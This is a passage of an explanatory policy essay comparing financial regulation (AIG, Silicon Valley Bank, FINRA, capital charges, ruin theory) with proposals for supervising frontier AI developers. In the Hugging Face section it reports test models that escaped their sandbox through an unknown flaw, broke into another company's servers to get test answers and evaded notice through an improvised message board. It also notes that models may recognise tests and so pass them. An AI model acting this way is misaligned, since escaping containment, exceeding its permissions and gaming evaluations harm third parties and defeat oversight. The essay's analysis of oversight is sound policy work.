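Much of the money went through AIG to the banks and funds on the other side of its contracts. The cash gain is a poor measure of what the support cost because it doesn't account for the risk the public took. Using a broader measure, the Congressional Budget Office estimated a $15 billion loss on the Treasury's part of the rescue. AIG had never paid a premium for this public backstop.

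### Who supervised AIG

State regulators oversaw more than 70 of AIG's insurance companies. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that regulated savings banks, supervised the parent company because AIG owned a savings bank. The savings bank had $1.1 billion in assets (OTS testimony, 2010), about a thousandth of the group's total.

The Office of Thrift Supervision did examine AIG Financial Products. Its *Targeted Review* (2007) covers parts of the risk management of what was by then a $119 billion business. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the agency judged the risk in the swaps too small to measure and put off a closer look. The examiners finished in July 2007, the same month Goldman Sachs sent AIG its first collateral demand. John Reich, who directed the agency, told the commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" how large AIG's liability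 on the swaps was.

The OTS said that it could do little about the subsidiary because credit derivatives markets were unregulated, according to *US regulation*, a trade press report. The commission was unconvinced. European law required a foreign financial group to have a home supervisor responsible for the whole group, and the OTS had worked to persuade the European Union that it filled that role for AIG. Reich later said he had not understood what the role involved.

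Congress abolished the OTS after the crisis. *AIG Remains in TARP*, a report by the rescue programme's inspector general, noted that AIG's non-insurance business had gone more than two years without a consolidated banking regulator. A council of federal regulators put the whole group under Federal Reserve supervision from 2013 to 2017.

### Non-bank finance today

The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, put the assets of all financial firms other than banks at $256.8 trillion in 2024. These assets made up 51% of the world's financial assets and grew twice as fast as banks' assets that year. The total includes pension funds and insurers, which have rules of their own. A narrower measure, which counts only lending that may carry bank-like risks, was $76.3 trillion, or about 15% of all financial assets.

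Private credit, in which funds lend directly to medium-sized companies, is a current worry. EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026) reports that these vehicles' assets have grown from about $240 billion in 2012. The Financial Stability Board's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) attributes the growth partly to the stricter bank rules that followed the crisis, and warns that no long recession has tested the market at its present size.

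Unlike conduits, most of these funds raise money that investors cannot withdraw for years, so they are harder to run on, and the investors are supposed to bear the losses. If they do, moving the loans out of banks makes the system safer. The Standard's *Watchdog flags risks in banks' growing private credit ties* puts banks' exposure at less than 0.5% of their assets, but it also reports that several managers had recently limited withdrawals from newer funds that do allow them.

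Life insurers may hold the larger share of the risk, and could have about 10% of their portfolios in private credit. Their capital requirements depend partly on credit ratings, and small, little-known agencies sometimes rate these loans. *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* (Berry, 2026) describes how some insurers have also moved long-term promises to policyholders into offshore reinsurers and subsidiaries, which makes it harder for state regulators to tell whether enough money backs those promises. The Financial Stability Board could give only a wide range for the size of the private credit market, $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, because regulators define it differently and do not collect the same data on it.

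### What the triggers for AI rules leave out

AI rules also have a perimeter. Lawmakers usually define it by the release of a model, the computing power used to train it, or the developer's revenue or spending, and each of these triggers misses some cases.

| Activity | Release | Training compute | Revenue or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer uses a new model only internally | Missed | Covered if the model is large | Covered |
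| A contractor tests a model with its safeguards off | Missed | Model covered, contractor perhaps not | Developer covered, contractor perhaps not |
| A small company adapts an open-weight model | Covered if it releases the result | Usually missed | Missed |
| A foreign developer publishes a model's weights | Covered on paper, hard to enforce | The same | The same |

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan set out the problems with the compute trigger. They use the example of a Californian bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to longer reasoning, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly fell below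 the threshold, yet it could beat many larger ones at coding.

There is also room for choice in which operations to count. Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations on the main training run, 0.15 × 10²⁶ on repeating parts that failed, and 0.1 × 10²⁶ on having another model write training examples. The total is just over the threshold if everything counts and under it if either extra is left out. Developers could arrange their training to stay below the threshold, much as banks arranged their guarantees.

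A law could instead apply to any model found to have a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack. According to OpenAI (2026), it had left off the safeguards that block such behaviour in its products to measure the full extent of the models' abilities. The test network let the models do little more than install software through an internal server, but they found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its production database to get them.

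The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into accounts of other companies' customers and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems. On 27 June a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call let the test continue. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

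The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A law requiring safety checks before release would never have applied to it, and the harm came from the kind of test such a law would require. A rule triggered by compute might have covered the prototype, depending on its size. General law still applied, but Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI only in August, after the break-in.

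Meta, like Anthropic, has since said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Developers hire outside firms for some tests, and a law that binds only the developer may not cover the firm whose network the model runs on. Bank regulators deal with a similar problem by holding a bank responsible for work it outsources.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover companies based on their size. Their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The law would then cover everything the company does at the frontier, including its internal models, computer security and staff vetting. It would also cover risks that no single model creates. For example, a developer might have one model that is a skilled agent but lacks knowledge of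 pathogens, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The danger would come from using them together.

The approach avoids some arguments about definitions. A rule that requires a report on each new model has to say when an updated model becomes new. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in its systems, and also whenever it makes a major decision that could add to the risk. The rules could require anything from such reports to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between them.

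A company might try to stay under the spending limit by splitting up, for example into two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Banking law prevents this by counting companies under common control together, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that approach to work better for AI because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Training leading models is also harder to move outside the rules than lending is, because any fund with investors can make a loan but few organizations can pay to train such a model.

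AIG shows the limits of this kind of law, since it had a supervisor for the whole group. The Office of Thrift Supervision had the authority to examine AIG Financial Products and did so, but it missed the danger because it lacked the expertise and did not regard the unit as its main job. At OpenAI, a quarterly report would probably have arrived too late, because the alert of 27 June came about two weeks before the breach. An inspector who had access to the company's security alerts and understood them might have asked why the test was still running.

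Governments that rely on a foreign AI developer's home regulator face the same difficulty the European Union did when it relied on the US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) to oversee AIG. The regulator may be the company's official supervisor without knowing what the company is doing.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers below the spending threshold that triggers the rules. The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a company far below the threshold could eventually build what only the largest can build today, or adapt open weights for much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They still think the largest developers need separate rules, because the newest risks will appear there first, but they admit they have no very good answer for smaller developers. Strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty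 and might fail without agreement between countries, so they favour heavy spending on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

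## Bank-style capital and supervision proposed for AI developers

A law that covers the right companies achieves little unless someone can see what they are doing. Banking law therefore separates regulation, which means written rules such as minimum capital requirements, from supervision, in which examiners look inside a particular bank, judge how well its managers run it and can order changes. Most people who want to treat AI developers like banks want supervision, though some also want capital requirements.

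### Resident examiners

In the United States, the Federal Reserve keeps teams of examiners inside the banks it oversees, as do the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and a third federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). These resident examiners meet staff and managers, read internal documents and follow the bank's daily work. They judge whether managers control the bank's risks, because a bank can have its paperwork in order and still fail to do so.

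An examiner who finds a weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding of a problem the bank must fix quickly. If the bank does not, the agency can bring an enforcement action. Examiners also rate each bank on six things, including management. In a November 2025 speech reproduced by Mondo Visione, Fed governor Michael Barr said the management rating ties the others together, because bad management rarely shows up first as a shortage of capital or cash. He cited research finding that closely supervised banks have steadier income and fewer loan losses, and are as profitable as others. Barr ran the Fed's supervision until early 2025, so he has a stake in that conclusion.

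### Examiners inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down to give work on preventing risks time to catch up with what the models can do (Amodei, 2026). He first proposed giving outside evaluators the same access to a developer's systems as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would too. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent and asked governments to make the arrangement official.

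Placing evaluators inside AI companies would be a large change from current practice. Outside testers now get access when a company chooses to give it, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A tester who sees a model for a few weeks before release learns little about how it behaved in training. An on-site evaluator with a company computer could have read the alert that OpenAI received before the Hugging Face break-in. But an invited evaluator can't order the company to stop a test, and the company can withdraw the invitation if it finds the evaluator a nuisance.

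In the Financial Times that month, Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes proposed a new federal office for AI supervision with the power to make binding rules. Its examiners would work alongside each frontier developer from the earliest stages of a model's design.

They would also run stress tests. An examiner might present a company with a scenario in which its AI system has taken control of a power grid, a payment network or a transport system. Without having seen the scenario beforehand, staff would have to show that they could override the system by hand or shut it down. Hughes compares this with the Fed's annual test, whose scenarios he describes as secret, but the Fed kept only its loss models secret. Keeping the scenario secret still makes sense, because a rehearsed shutdown drill reveals little about how staff would respond to a surprise.

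### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though examiners were supervising it. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and its depositors ran. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision (2023) found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks.

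The review blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not made it fix the weaknesses they found quickly enough. American Banker's *Fed's Barr* adds that supervisors had noted clear mismanagement months before the collapse.

The reasons supervisors were slow are disputed. Barr, who led the review, partly blamed the Fed's response to a 2018 law that loosened rules for medium-sized banks, and a policy change that made supervisors less assertive. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepts that the supervisors failed but puts more weight on inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises. Barr favoured stricter rules, so his explanation needs more caution than the number of warnings recorded in the bank's file.

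Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had months to act, but OpenAI's staff had about two weeks between the alert and the break-in, so an AI examiner would need the power to halt a test the same day. Some halts would be mistaken. If an examiner stopped a risky internal test for one day ten times a year and was wrong nine times, the developer would lose nine days of work on those tests. Withdrawing a product that millions of people use would be far more disruptive, so a law could let an examiner pause an internal test at once but require an agency or a judge to approve a withdrawal.

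Examiners can also grow too close to the people they watch. The OCC therefore limits a lead examiner to five years at one bank, and Hughes suggests three for AI because the technology changes fast. But rotation loses some of the experience behind examiners' judgement, which Barr's speech describes as slow to build and hard to replace. If a new examiner needs a year to understand a developer's systems, that year takes up a third of a three-year posting but only a fifth of a five-year one.

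With only about five frontier developers, an examiner might rotate through most of them in a career and then take a better-paid job at one. Rotation also wouldn't have helped much at Silicon Valley Bank if the Fed is right about the causes, because a new examiner would have inherited the same 31 warnings and the same instructions from superiors.

Those instructions can change without a new law. In 2025 the Fed dropped its presumption that a large bank with serious deficiencies should face an enforcement action. The FDIC and the OCC proposed to limit most enforcement actions and most matters requiring attention to cases of "material financial risk". Barr objected that this would keep examiners from acting until it was too late. A similar limit on AI examiners might stop them from objecting to a poorly isolated test network until it caused a measurable loss.

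### A FINRA for AI

An industry can also employ its own examiners. Every American stockbroking firm that deals with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by its members' fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

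In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and experts would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition for selling a model in the United States.

That month, Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that, like FINRA, would report to the SEC. Companies had complained about unpredictable interventions, such as the export controls that made Anthropic temporarily disable two of its models in June. The plan left open how the body would test models, who would fund it and what the SEC would do, and Trump had not yet seen it.

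*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) makes the fullest argument for such a self-regulatory body. Thomas, a law student at Harvard, argues that a developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers to competitors. If Congress made membership compulsory, every developer would bear the same delay, and companies could agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law. Staff who build the models would help write the rules, and the body could pay market salaries, which a government agency cannot.

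He also wants the AI body to act faster than Congress. FINRA can put minor rule changes into effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. The AI body could update its tests the same way. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological knowledge, its developer would have to complete further tests before release, and the body could suspend a model whose developer skipped them.

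Thomas concedes that self-regulation in finance has had scandals. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5, so a customer paid an extra $125 to buy and sell 1,000 shares. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the governing board.

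FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen. Thomas would give each AI member a seat on the board, so a majority of independent directors would require at least 13 more seats. He thinks a small membership makes the body easier for the public to watch, but it also makes it easier for rivals to coordinate, as the Nasdaq dealers did.

Directors from outside the industry may not stay independent either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of "composition drift", in which the interests of the public's representatives gradually change. It proposes that companies could fund shared testing equipment but not the work of deciding what counts as safe. It also notes that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every developer's best models would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets.

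The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, worries that a FINRA for AI could in effect become a federal agency. It describes how the SEC gradually gained control of the private bodies it was meant to oversee, until it determined many of their rules.

### Who would write the rules

Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws the opposite lesson from finance. He thinks self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow part but cannot replace public oversight. He also fears a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

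The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire the regulation they are subject to and shape it for their own benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies this argument to Amodei's essay. Karpf (2026) similarly argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. An agreement among the companies to slow down would tend to keep them in their current order.

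Thomas answers that safety rules would hardly protect the leading developers, because training a frontier model already costs billions and the rules would add little to that. This addresses the worry about compliance costs, but a rule can favour incumbents even if it costs little to follow. For example, a ban on publishing model weights would cost nothing to a company that sells access to its models, but would close down a rival whose whole business is open models. There may be good safety reasons for such a ban, so it matters who decides whether to impose it.

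In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, compares the AI companies' promises with Meta's efforts to govern itself, which began in 2018 and which she thinks served mainly to keep the government away. She wants prosecutors to use existing law on negligence and defective products now, and Congress to add mandatory testing and independent supervision. She cites nationally chartered banks as evidence that the United States can regulate a risky industry through public institutions.

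### Auditors and written standards

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) opposes both an AI agency and a FINRA-style body. He reads the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in Trump v. Slaughter as leaving every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. On that reading, a president could dismiss any AI regulator who displeased him. This complicates Hughes's proposal, because examiners in a new AI office would lack a protection that the Fed's examiners have.

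Gadinis proposes a board that would set requirements for frontier AI developers, with independent auditors checking compliance, modeled on the system for international accounting standards. The accounting profession's own bodies founded a committee to write those standards in 1973. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules until it reformed, and in 2001 its successor became independent of the industry that funded it. Board members worked full-time, gave up their positions at firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

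Private checking of this kind is an old idea in AI policy. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. Thomas objects that the government would have to verify the private regulators' results and would end up running the same tests itself.

Auditors do best when a standard specifies exactly what to look for. They can check whether a developer ran a test, kept its logs and told its board, but no written standard yet settles the scientific question of whether the test would have caught a dangerous model. Companies also usually choose and pay their auditors. Enron's auditor approved its accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001.

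### Capital charges and automatic triggers

Bank supervisors also look across all banks for risks that build up together. One proposal would apply this approach to the models AI developers use internally. A developer that found a dangerous ability or a security breach would report it to a government clearinghouse, which would warn those who could defend against it. This could have helped in 2026, when several developers' models broke out of poorly configured tests.

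The proposal also borrows from capital rules. Regulators would track three numbers for each developer: the computing power at risk, the hours testers have spent trying to make its models misbehave, and a score for how robustly the models do what their developers intend. Required safeguards would increase automatically with a developer's computing power. For example, a rule might require 1,000 hours of testing for every 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that tripled its computing power would have to triple its testing or restrict the model's use.

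An automatic trigger would not depend on examiners' willingness to act, which was lacking at Silicon Valley Bank. But hours of testing measure effort, and a developer could meet the target with thousands of hours of tests that the model recognized as tests.

Another proposal would make developers hold capital in proportion to their models' misalignment, meaning how far the models depart from what their developers intend. It sets illustrative charges as a share of revenue from selling the model's output. The table applies these charges to a developer with $50 billion of that revenue. If shareholders want a 10% annual return and the capital earns 3% in safe assets, each dollar held costs the company 7 cents a year.

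| Model | Charge | Capital | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, with most outputs formally verified | 1–3% | $0.5–1.5 billion | $35–105 million |
| General, with outside tests passed | 5–10% | $2.5–5 billion | $175–350 million |
| Highly capable, with reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% | $10–17.5 billion | $700 million–$1.2 billion |

Moving from the bottom row to the middle one would save the developer at least $350 million a year. A safety measure that achieved this for $200 million would pay for itself, and the charge is meant to create that incentive.

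It is less clear what the capital would pay for. A bank's capital protects its depositors, but a misaligned model would mostly harm people who have no contract with its developer and would have to win a lawsuit to get any of the money. The $17.5 billion would cover most of a $20 billion liability but only about a sixth of a $100 billion one. The rule would also have to require developers to keep the money in safe assets. Otherwise, a developer could raise $17.5 billion from shareholders and spend it on data centres, which might lose much of their value after a disaster caused by its own models.

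The charge might not deter the richest developers. The New Indian Express reports that investors expect Anthropic's share listing to value it at more than $2 trillion. A company worth that much could raise $17.5 billion by selling less than 1% of itself. A start-up with the same revenue but less eager investors would find the rule much harder to meet. Because the charge depends on revenue, it would be zero for a model that nobody pays to use, such as the research prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in.

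The proposal also requires measuring misalignment, which it leaves to independent researchers using formal proofs, attempts to make the model misbehave and tests of its behaviour. A proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that a model won't break into a server. The other methods depend on tests that models may recognize as tests. The $350 million that rewards a safer model would equally reward a lenient assessment, much as German banks saved capital by underestimating defaults.

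### What governments and companies had adopted by December 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor and a committee of independent directors to oversee the results.

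Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, and it doesn't specify what the auditors must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies still decide how far their own oversight goes. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

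Large banks have had the same four layers for decades. UBS had internal controls, internal auditors, outside auditors and a board in 2007. The accord leaves out the examiner who works for the public and can order changes.

The companies later agreed on dates with the White House, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold the first board committee reviews by the later date. The government's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time, 120 days after Trump announced the force on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its remit.

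Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by early December. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require independent audits and incident reports from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Hughes says this falls short of real public supervision. Developers would hire their own evaluators, though only from a federally approved list. He compares this to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. The bill also would not create a supervisor to oversee developers directly or place resident examiners inside them.

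Anthropic has been promoting its own bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have fallen short of that risk threshold. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

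A bill that Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in November would have the National Security Agency review powerful AI models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Like other rules triggered by release, the bill would not cover models that developers use only internally.

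Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would let states keep their own stricter laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.

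## The insolvency of a firm and the ruin of a civilization

Bank supervisors expect some banks to fail, and they plan for what happens next. Anyone who applies their rules to AI developers also adopts that expectation, which is reasonable only if a failure leaves enough people and institutions intact to deal with it.

### Three sizes of failure

A firm fails when it cannot pay what it owes. A financial system fails when so many firms run out of capital or cash at the same time that payments and lending would stop without government help. Civilizational ruin is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

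In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides disasters into endurable ones, after which the victims can recover or cope, and terminal ones, which kill or permanently cripple them. A worldwide recession is endurable, while a genocide is terminal for the people it destroys but not for humanity.

| | One firm fails | A financial system fails | Civilization is ruined |
|---|---|---|---|
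| Who can pay? | Competitors, guarantee funds, the government | The government and central bank, or other countries | Nobody |
| Whom can they compensate? | Customers and creditors | Depositors and some creditors, but few of the people who lose their jobs | Nobody |
| Who can learn from it? | Supervisors and other firms | Governments everywhere | Nobody who can use the lesson |

Some disasters fall between the last two columns. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by Bostrom, quotes a thought experiment in which Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he believed most people see it the other way around. His reason was that the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and the survivors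 of the 99% war could rebuild. With about eight billion people alive today, 80 million would survive that war. They could learn from it, but nobody outside the disaster would be left to compensate them.

People could also survive the ruin of their civilization. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a permanent loss of human control over AI as an absorbing state. The victims might be alive and know exactly what had gone wrong, but they could not reverse it.

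The case against using financial standards for such losses rests on four claims about finance:

1. Regulators tolerate failures because somebody else survives to pay for them.
2. Capital works because people count the losses in money.
3. Regulators set their numbers by looking at past failures.
4. They write their rules after disasters.

None of this is possible for civilizational ruin. But the claims hold better for some parts of finance than for others, and they are hardest to defend for systemic crises.

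### Who pays, and who takes over

A supervisor can let an insurer fail because another insurer can take over its policies and a guarantee fund can cover the shortfall. Both depend on other insurers having survived, and humanity has no other civilization to rescue it.

Governments could wind up an AI developer as a business, since its customers could move to a competitor. Its models would be harder to deal with, because a liquidator has to raise money for the creditors, and the most valuable asset might be the weights of a model the developer had judged too dangerous to release.

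In a systemic crisis, almost everyone who could cover the losses has also lost money. The United States government rescued AIG, but its tax revenue came from the economy that the crisis had damaged. Ireland could not afford to rescue its banks alone and had to borrow abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do. When a crisis is worldwide, governments mostly borrow from their own citizens, and taxpayers repay the debt in later, better years. Much of the loss is permanent, such as the wages of people who could not find work.

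Regulators therefore accept crises in which no payer is fully outside the damage, and they rely on the economy to recover. The usual claim that an outsider covers the losses is too strong, but this dependence on recovery is an even better reason not to apply a 0.5% standard to the ruin of a civilization, which would destroy the future income that governments borrow against.

One proposed limit for AI is far looser than the insurers' standard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, gives as an example a cap of 1% per month on the existential risk that each frontier company may create. A company that stayed at the cap for a year would create a risk of about 11%, more than twenty times the risk of insolvency that Solvency II allows an insurer. Five such companies would together create a risk of about 45% if their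 risks were independent.

The group's example makes sense only in light of what it expects without the cap. It estimates a 75% chance of losing control if developers go at full speed through the 18 months before AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. That is an average hazard of 7.7% a month, so the cap would be a large improvement. But a monthly cap does not limit total risk. A single company at the cap runs a 17% risk over 18 months, or 26% if the rule slows it so that the same progress takes 30 months.

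### Losses counted in money

A bank's capital protects depositors because the bank can give back exactly what they lost, but money can't restore what people lose when they die. Levine (2025), in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, points out that nobody would pay damages for human extinction, because no plaintiffs would remain.

Yet insurers pay for deaths every day, through life policies and liability claims, and the money goes to the families. Extinction would leave no families to pay, so this objection is again about the lack of survivors.

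Capital also gives owners something to lose, which can make them more careful. This works badly for judgment-proof developers, and Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that governments are judgment-proof too when the risk is existential. He therefore proposes that the government collect the money in advance, by charging every developer above a computing threshold a fee for each training run based on its estimated risk.

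Suppose the government values a life at $1 million, which puts eight billion lives at $8 quadrillion. It would charge a developer $8 billion for a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and a developer that halved the chance would save $4 billion. Trout would spend part of the money on safety research.

He would estimate the risk by surveying experts with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. If 30% of the experts put the risk above one in a million, but on average they had expected only 15% to do so, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. The method suits extinction because it scores answers without checking them against the outcome, but for the same reason it cannot expose a mistake that most of the experts share.

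*The Precautionary Principle*, a 2014 paper on the mathematics of ruin, would rule out any such fee. It argues that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and outweighs any benefit, however small the probability. This reasoning has trouble ranking dangers, since a one-in-a-trillion chance of infinite harm is as bad as a one-in-two chance. Inaction would also fail the test, because asteroids and volcanoes could end humanity too. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of doing so in any year. *The Precautionary Principle* avoids ruling out inaction by treating the risks that life has survived for billions of years as practically zero. That does not settle what to do about a new technology that creates one danger and reduces another.

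### Counting past failures

No one would be alive to record human extinction, so its absence from the record is weak evidence of safety. The absence of a civilization-ending nuclear war since 1945, for example, is consistent with annual risks that differ tenfold. Humanity would have had a 67% chance of reaching 2026 without such a war if the annual risk had been 0.5%, and a 96% chance if it had been 0.05%.

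Bostrom notes that our survival over hundreds of thousands of years is reassuring about natural dangers but not about ones we have recently created. We have to estimate the new dangers by analysis, and he stresses that the analysis may be wrong. Suppose experts calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their analysis contains a serious mistake, and in that case the true risk is one in 100, the overall risk is about eleven times their figure.

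Financial regulators depend on past failures less than the third claim suggests. They can study more than 150 systemic crises since 1970, but *The Precautionary Principle* blames the 2008 crash partly on trust in data from the calm decades before it. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) warns that an authority that measures risk from past market outcomes will probably seriously misjudge how the system behaves under stress. The IAIS also filled gaps in its data with judgement when it set its standard.

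An insurer's bad judgement at least shows up in its accounts within a few years. A mistake about extinction would give no such warning, so a narrower version of this claim still holds.

### Rules written after disasters

Governments set up the Basel Committee after the bank failures of 1974 and rewrote its rules after 2008. Hurricane Andrew prompted similar changes in catastrophe models, as did the attacks of 2001 in terrorism insurance. Bostrom calls this the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience. He concludes that it is unworkable for existential risks, where precautions have to be good enough the first time.

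Computer scientists study a formal version of this problem in online learning, where a program improves by trying actions and observing the results. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains that trial and error works only if every mistake can be repaired, and studies learners that can ask for help instead. AI developers could ask for help too, but nobody they could ask has experienced a catastrophe caused by AI.

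Financial regulators have been slow to act even after disasters. The first Basel capital standard came fourteen years after the 1974 bank failures. LTCM's near collapse in 1998 led to little new regulation, and a decade later banks lost far more on crowded positions. The trading rules that followed still did not apply in the largest Western markets in early December 2026. This record weakens the case for applying the same approach to AI, because regulators needed several attempts and many years even though every failure was survivable.

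### What could grow like a reserve

An insurer in Lundberg's model may survive forever, because premiums tend to add to its reserve faster than claims drain it, making ruin less likely over time. But a civilization that faces the same chance of ruin every year gets no safer as the years pass. *The Precautionary Principle* warns that a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin, repeated often enough, makes ruin certain.

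Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a civilization has a chance of surviving forever if and only if its hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe per period, adds up to a finite total over all future time. The probability of surviving forever is e raised to minus that total. The table compares three made-up hazard paths that all start at 0.5% a year.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive forever |
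|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Falls by 2% of itself every year | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| 0.5% divided by the number of the year | 97% | 96% | 0% |

On the last path, ruin is eventually certain, but it would take about 10⁶⁰ years to become more likely than not. Eventual certainty is therefore a poor objection by itself. The risk that builds up over the centuries people care about is what matters, and it is large at a constant 0.5%.

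For AI, the closest equivalent of an insurer's reserve may be knowledge of how to make models safe. In Gan's models, safety research builds up a stock of this knowledge, which lowers the danger of every later AI model. Each addition of a fixed size halves the hazard, much as each extra unit of reserve reduces an insurer's ruin probability by a roughly constant factor.

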